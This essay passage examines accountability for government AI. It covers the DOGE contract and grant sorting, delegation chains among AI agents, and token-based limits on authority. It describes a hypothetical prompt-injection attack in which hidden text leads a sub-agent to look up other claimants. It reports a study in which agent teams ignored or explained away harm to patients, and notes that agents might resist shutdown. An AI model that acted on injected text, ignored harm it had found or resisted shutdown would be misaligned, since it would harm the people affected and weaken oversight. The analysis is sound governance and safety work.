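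Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, proposes building limits into the system before anyone uses it, covering what it may optimize, which data it may use, when it must hand a case to a person and when poor results must trigger a shutdown. Vendors would have to show that they meet these limits before winning a contract. Officials ignored warnings in all three cases, so an automatic shutdown could have helped in each. Contract requirements would have applied to Michigan's vendors but not to the Dutch tax authority, which ran its own model, or to the Australian officials who adopted averaging.

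None of these proposals does much about agencies' financial incentives. Taxpayers, including the victims, funded the compensation in all three places. While Michigan used MiDAS, the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million, more than seven times the class settlement. The state legislature set aside the money for that settlement years after the director had left. Agencies have a reason not to look for their mistakes if they keep the penalties they collect and don't pay the compensation.

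## What changes when an AI agent can delegate in turn?

In the Dutch, Australian and Michigan cases, people created the links in the chain beforehand, by statute, contract or appointment, so courts and inquiries could trace them later. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions, can add links while it works. It may pass parts of a task to other agents, which may divide those parts again. The public body that set the task may not know in advance how many links there will be.

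### How an agent divides a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out how an agent could delegate well. The agent breaks the goal into parts and works out which can run at the same time. For each part, it looks for an agent, a tool or a person with the right abilities and specifies what they must return. Some recipients get a narrow instruction, while others may choose their own sub-goals. An agent may even be given the task of delegating, which means finding others and handing out the work.

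*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers in such a chain. The person whose request or data starts the work is at the top, followed by the organization that sets up the system and supplies its passwords, the orchestrator (the main agent, which plans), the sub-agents it calls on, and tools such as databases and email. The paper cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, using one connection standard alone.

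### One question about a benefit

Suppose a county's benefits office uses an AI agent to answer claimants' questions. A woman writes that her October payment fell by $180. She suspects that her employer reported one week's pay twice, and she asks the office to change nothing until she has sent her payslips.

The orchestrator asks a sub-agent to list the payments and reported earnings on her case for September and October. That instruction leaves out her suspicion and her request to wait. The sub-agent retrieves monthly totals from the database, which show that her earnings rose and her benefit fell by the amount the rules require. The orchestrator then tells her the payment was correct. The sub-agent had no reason to request the weekly entries, which would have shown the duplicate.

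| | What it knows about the request | What it needs to do | What it may be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The whole message | Read her file and draft a reply | Read and change every file |
| Sub-agent | A case number and two months | Read her payments and earnings | Read and change every file |
| Database | A query | Return a few rows | Return or change whatever the password permits |

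The last column applies if the programmers gave the sub-agent the orchestrator's password because it was easier. Each agent in the chain then has less information about the request than the one before it, but no less authority.

This becomes dangerous if someone uploads a document to the file and hides text in it telling AI systems to look up other claimants. A language model can mistake such text for an instruction, a form of attack called prompt injection. The database then returns the records because the password is valid. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with real authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. A valid password doesn't show that the right person authorized that particular action for that task, so Surapani and colleagues want this checked each time an agent uses a tool.

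### Veterans' contracts and a two-day-old program

Two well-documented uses of language models by the US government were simpler than this, because the models did not delegate to anything else. In both, the building stage consisted only of writing a prompt, the instructions a person gives a language model. Allegheny County's researchers had chosen a target label, trained a model on thousands of old cases and tested it on others. An official with a general-purpose model can skip those steps.

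Both cases involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. In February 2025 an executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. ProPublica reports that DOGE gave the VA review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, who finished the first version of a program to sort the contracts on his second day.

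The program ran each contract through an older OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as its value, and then to decide whether it was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. ProPublica also obtained the prompts and showed them to experts. The prompts instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag "soft services", anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and work that VA staff could do themselves. They did not define DEI or explain how to recognize a necessary consultant. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words.

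The system flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, after finding none of the details it was looking for. It cited a lack of evidence of a medical purpose, so missing information counted against the contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The repeated figure should have been easy to spot, and Lavingia says VA staff later corrected such errors.

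The prompts also contained a judgment about how serious each kind of mistake was. Someone had added clarifications after earlier runs, and ProPublica found that all of them addressed cases where the model had flagged too little rather than too much. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had thought an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. He says the VA ended no contract without human review, and the VA describes several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. But employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defense to 255 characters.

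The model's influence on the final decisions is hard to judge. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA said it had canceled nearly 600. ProPublica found at least two dozen of those canceled contracts on the model's list. ProPublica also reported that congressional Democrats later counted 655 cancellations and complained that the VA's lists were incomplete. Reviewers evidently did not cancel everything the model flagged, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they kept the right contracts.

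Coglianese's defense of machine learning in government depends on officials setting a precise objective. The prompt supplied none of the sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staffing that he told ProPublica is needed to decide which jobs the VA could do in-house.

### The humanities grants

The other case reached a court. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, together worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) calls this the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history.

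Two DOGE employees with backgrounds in technology had sorted the grants with ChatGPT. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* quotes the prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be factual, run under 120 characters, and start with yes or no. The words "at all" set a very low threshold. According to the Miami Herald, one employee testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know what ChatGPT understood by it.

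ChatGPT received only abbreviated descriptions from a spreadsheet, according to a passage of the ruling quoted by Techdirt (2026). One of the two employees then put the reasons ChatGPT generated into the final spreadsheets alongside recommendations from NEH staff. The projects labeled as DEI included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, the Free Speech Center reports.

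In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the NEH's founding statute and the rights to free speech and equal protection, and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. For the awards at issue, the statute lets the agency's chair end a grant only if the recipient has substantially failed to meet the grant's purposes or the legal criteria. McMahon found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority over the selection and termination of NEH grants" without legal basis, as quoted by the SDNY Blog.

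McMahon therefore looked for who held real authority, much as the European court did with credit scores. She treated ChatGPT as a tool the officials had chosen, so its part in the sorting did not excuse them. PBS quotes her calling the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". That objection would apply equally if clerks had sorted the grants by hand, so the ruling is not a general objection to language models.

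### Authority that can only shrink

In the invented benefits office, the most direct repair is to make sure that each delegate receives less authority than its delegator has. Let $A_0$ be everything the office's system may do, and let $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n$ be the limits that successive delegators set. The last agent in the chain may then do only

$$A_n = A_0 \cap S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n,$$

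that is, only what every limit permits. Adding a link can reduce this set but never enlarge it. The orchestrator's limit might be this claimant's file for ten minutes, and the sub-agent's might be reading her payments and earnings for two months, within 60 seconds. If hidden text told the sub-agent to look up her neighbors, the database would refuse.

Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation. They would enforce it with access tokens based on macaroons, a technique published in 2014. A macaroon is a list of restrictions with a signature computed step by step:

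$$\sigma_0 = H(k, \text{token name}), \qquad \sigma_i = H(\sigma_{i-1}, r_i).$$

- $k$ is a secret key that only the issuer and the database know.
- $r_i$ is the $i$-th restriction, such as "read only".
- $H$ is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backward.

Whoever holds the token has the restrictions and the latest signature, $\sigma_i$, so they can add a restriction by computing $\sigma_{i+1}$. Removing the last restriction would require $\sigma_{i-1}$, which they cannot recover. The database starts from $k$, recomputes the whole series and checks that the request obeys every restriction.

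This stops a sub-agent from widening its own authority, but it doesn't stop a careless orchestrator from handing over its own token without adding restrictions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate rules about which permissions an agent may pass on, and an outside check when the agent can't judge whether a recipient is trustworthy. They would also cancel tokens throughout the chain if a monitor detected suspicious behavior.

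Time limits fit easily into such a scheme. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give the example of a delegation that expires after ten seconds. Their system checks each action against both the organization's existing access rules and the delegations leading to the agent, so an office doesn't have to rewrite those rules. Limits on the number of links in a chain have received less attention. Tomašev and colleagues set no maximum, although a token could carry a counter that falls by one at each hand-over and blocks further delegation at zero.

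Narrow authority can make the loss of context worse. A sub-agent with access only to monthly totals could not have found the duplicate week even if it had suspected one. Somebody has to set the limits before knowing what the work will turn up.

Checking each action separately can also miss harm that builds up across actions. Reading one claimant's file may be fine, but reading 10,000 amounts to copying the database. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems. They found few documented deployments that reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterward.

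### Signed records and points where the agent must stop

When an orchestrator uses a sub-agent that delegates to a third agent, the office may have no direct dealings with the third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work it receives and sign a report on it. The orchestrator would then check the sub-agent's own work, along with signed evidence that the sub-agent checked the third agent's. No agent could escape responsibility by blaming the one below it. An investigator could at least find out who delegated what to whom, which was difficult in Michigan even with witnesses under oath. But a signature proves only that an agent approved the work, and an agent can approve bad work, just as a hurried official can.

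They therefore also propose that agents delegate only work whose result somebody can verify, and split a task further until each part meets this condition. It is easy to verify whether an earnings entry appears twice. But deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an interview takes judgment, and splitting that question into smaller ones may never produce one with a checkable answer.

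For long chains, they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Where these points fall should depend partly on whether an action can be undone. The benefits agent could draft a letter freely, for instance, but would have to stop before sending a demand for repayment.

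An AI agent has no money of its own unless somebody supplies it, so if it accepts liability, a company or agency must in practice cover any losses. That may be enough for a shopping assistant, but it is less useful in government. A company can promise to repay a claimant's losses, but it can't supply the legal authority to decide her case. Where a statute reserves a decision for an official, the agent has to go back to a person. If it does so too often, that person will start approving requests without reading them. To avoid this, Tomašev and colleagues would interrupt people mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, which assumes that the system can recognize those cases.

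Most of these ideas remain untested.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Tokens that holders can restrict but not widen | An established technique; Tomašev and colleagues only sketch its use in chains of AI agents |
| Delegations that narrow and expire | Ibrahim and Li give formal proofs and measure the computing cost on synthetic data |
| Signed records along the whole chain | Design only |
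| Delegating only what somebody can verify | Design only |
| Liability firebreaks | Design only |

Current standards for connecting agents also lack much of what the designs need. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the widely used Model Context Protocol gives a caller either full access to a tool or none. Another standard, A2A, lets agents exchange tasks but has no built-in way to require proof that a task was done properly.

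### Teams that miss what one agent catches

Good records and limits on authority would not ensure that any agent looks at the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents protects people as well as a single agent using the same model. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases.

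The instructions asked for two things that no program could achieve together. It had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating $n$ of the 100 patients costs an average of

$$500 + 35n$$

dollars each. Staying within budget means treating at most 14 patients, which would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Catching 95 percent means treating at least 27, at an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how much of each goal to give up.

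In the team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 with the two other models.

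On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others' gaps were 12 to 17 points. More capable models therefore don't reliably make safer teams, and an office can't predict a team's behavior by testing one agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which also affects groups of people. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer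 statistically significant.

This fits the explanation but doesn't quite prove it, since some other feature of a run could affect both the agents' behavior and the result. Another limitation is that the language model that coded the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

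Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager, didn't close it either. A group chat helped somewhat with two models.

The best remedy combined two changes. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's range with every model. On the news task, it left a gap of 8 points with Opus 4.6. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program. It seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts, while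 the lead made sure somebody checked the whole program.

A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score and ruin the budget, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better decision. The researchers use the single agent's choice as their target. This is a reasonable way to measure what a team changes, but it doesn't show that the single agent's choice was right. They tested only Claude models. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the study.

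The result is also in tension with the proposals for limiting authority. Attenuation gives each agent as little power as possible, but the successful safety lead could change everyone's work. A public body might instead let such an agent read everything and halt the process but not alter records, though the study didn't test that arrangement. The failure of the rule about reporting concerns suggests that liability firebreaks could fail too, since an agent that doesn't notice a problem won't stop to ask about it. However, the agents in the experiment reported to another agent, and a person might respond differently.

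### Offices that approve a system once

Public bodies would have to supervise such teams with their existing staff and procedures. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility approve a project at particular moments, such as when it starts or begins to use new data. Officials generally don't treat oversight as continuous after approval.

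That arrangement suits software that stays the same between approvals. An agent that connects to new tools or passes work across departments could need approval many times a day. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the staff who work with an agent must take over much of its supervision. But the officials described colleagues outside the digital units as overworked, short of technical skills and likely to see oversight as one more burden.

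Relations with the approving units were also often adversarial, and some officials reduced a project's scope before showing it to them. Projects went better when technical staff, subject experts and compliance staff worked together from the start. This evidence is thin, because it comes from six people recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and most of the problems predate agents. Still, it suggests that a public body could keep excellent logs but have nobody with the time and knowledge to read them.

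*New development* (2026), an article in the journal *Public Money and Management*, uses the term "delegation drift" for what can go wrong when governments adopt AI agents. It describes this problem in three relationships: between a person and the agent they use, between senior officials and subordinates who work with agents, and between a government and the firm that builds them. In each, the delegate knows more than the delegator and may pursue somewhat different goals. In the second, for example, a department head may believe that she has delegated a report to an experienced officer, when the officer has passed most of it to an agent. The article is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

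### Can agency law govern a machine?

Courts have long applied agency law to people who act on someone else's behalf and bring in others to help. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that this law is a good starting point for AI because it deals with the same problems of unequal knowledge, discretion and loyalty, and can fill gaps in instructions. A person who tells an AI agent to make a million dollars cannot list every method the agent must not use, but a general duty of loyalty covers some of what the instruction leaves out.

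Agency law also restricts sub-delegation, based on the same Latin maxim that limits public officials. A delegate may normally appoint another delegate only if it reasonably believes, based on the delegator's words or actions, that the delegator consents. The exception is an emergency in which the delegate can't reach the delegator and must act to protect the delegator's interests. The delegate remains responsible for the conduct of anyone it appoints.

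Kolt acknowledges that it is hard to say what an AI agent "reasonably believes". An office could avoid the question by listing in advance which sub-agents and tools its agent may use, and for what. The rule would still leave open whether a sub-agent must report problems only to the agent that appointed it or also to the office. In the benefits example, that would determine whether the office, and not just the orchestrator, was told about a duplicate entry.

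Kolt also sets out the main objection, that agency law's methods of control may not work on machines. Like simpler models, AI agents aren't motivated by pay or penalties by default. Developers might give an agent an interest in its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control, and the agent might resist being switched off. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, such as misunderstanding an unfamiliar case, which incentives may not fix.

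Monitoring is also difficult, since agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but these systems may fail in similar ways, and people who trust them may stop paying attention. Ending the relationship is the simplest sanction against a human delegate, but it can be expensive if an office depends on the AI agent.

The objection is strong against the parts of agency law that try to change the delegate's behavior, but weaker against the rules on who had authority and who must pay, because the people and companies behind an AI agent do respond to lawsuits. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure that makes AI agents' activities visible and assigns liability for harm. In government, liability would probably deter vendors more than public agencies, which pay compensation with taxpayers' money.

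Kolt's third principle, inclusivity, is that an agent should not serve its user at everyone else's expense. The duty of loyalty raises a related problem in a benefits office, where the agent works for the office but talks to claimants. A woman who tells it about her employer's mistake may assume that it represents her. Kolt discusses a duty for agents to disclose conflicts of interest, which here would mean telling her that the agent works for the office before she explains her case.
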